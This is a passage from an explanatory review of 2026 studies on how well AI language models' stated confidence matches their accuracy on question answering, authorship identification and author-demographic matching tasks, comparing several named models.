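But good calibration on one task doesn't reliably predict good calibration on another. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol as a question-answering agent. In the easier version of the test, it gave 123 answers with a confidence of 90% or more. Its average confidence in them was 98.5%, but only 82.9% were right, so 21 were wrong instead of the expected two or so.

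These confidence figures vary so little that they are almost useless for ranking the answers. In the harder version, where the evidence was more difficult to find, GPT-5.6 Sol gave only five of its 123 scored answers a confidence below 90%. Four of those five were wrong, so low confidence was a good sign of an error, but the other 22 of its 26 errors had a confidence of 90% or more. Claude Fable 5 spread its confidence over a wider range.

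Models can also differ greatly in how well they assess their own answers on a single task, and a model with low accuracy can still do this well. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) asked models to identify who wrote texts such as stories, papers and reviews, which is very difficult. Claude Opus 5.5 was right 16.9% of the time and stated an average confidence of 14.9%. GPT-6.1 Sol was right 10.9% of the time, with an average confidence of 13.9%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was right only 5% of the time but stated an average confidence of 43%. Only 0.4% of all Claude Opus 5.5's answers were wrong and had a stated confidence of 80% or more, compared with 5.1% for the DeepSeek model.

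Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, found less encouraging results when models had to match three short texts to the ages and genders of their authors. Five of six models were not right more often when they were more confident. The tests used the same three texts more than a thousand times, so they show very little about the models' confidence in general. Even the average confidence levels are hard to interpret. Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time with an average confidence of 67%, so a user who took its confidence literally would have rechecked many right answers.
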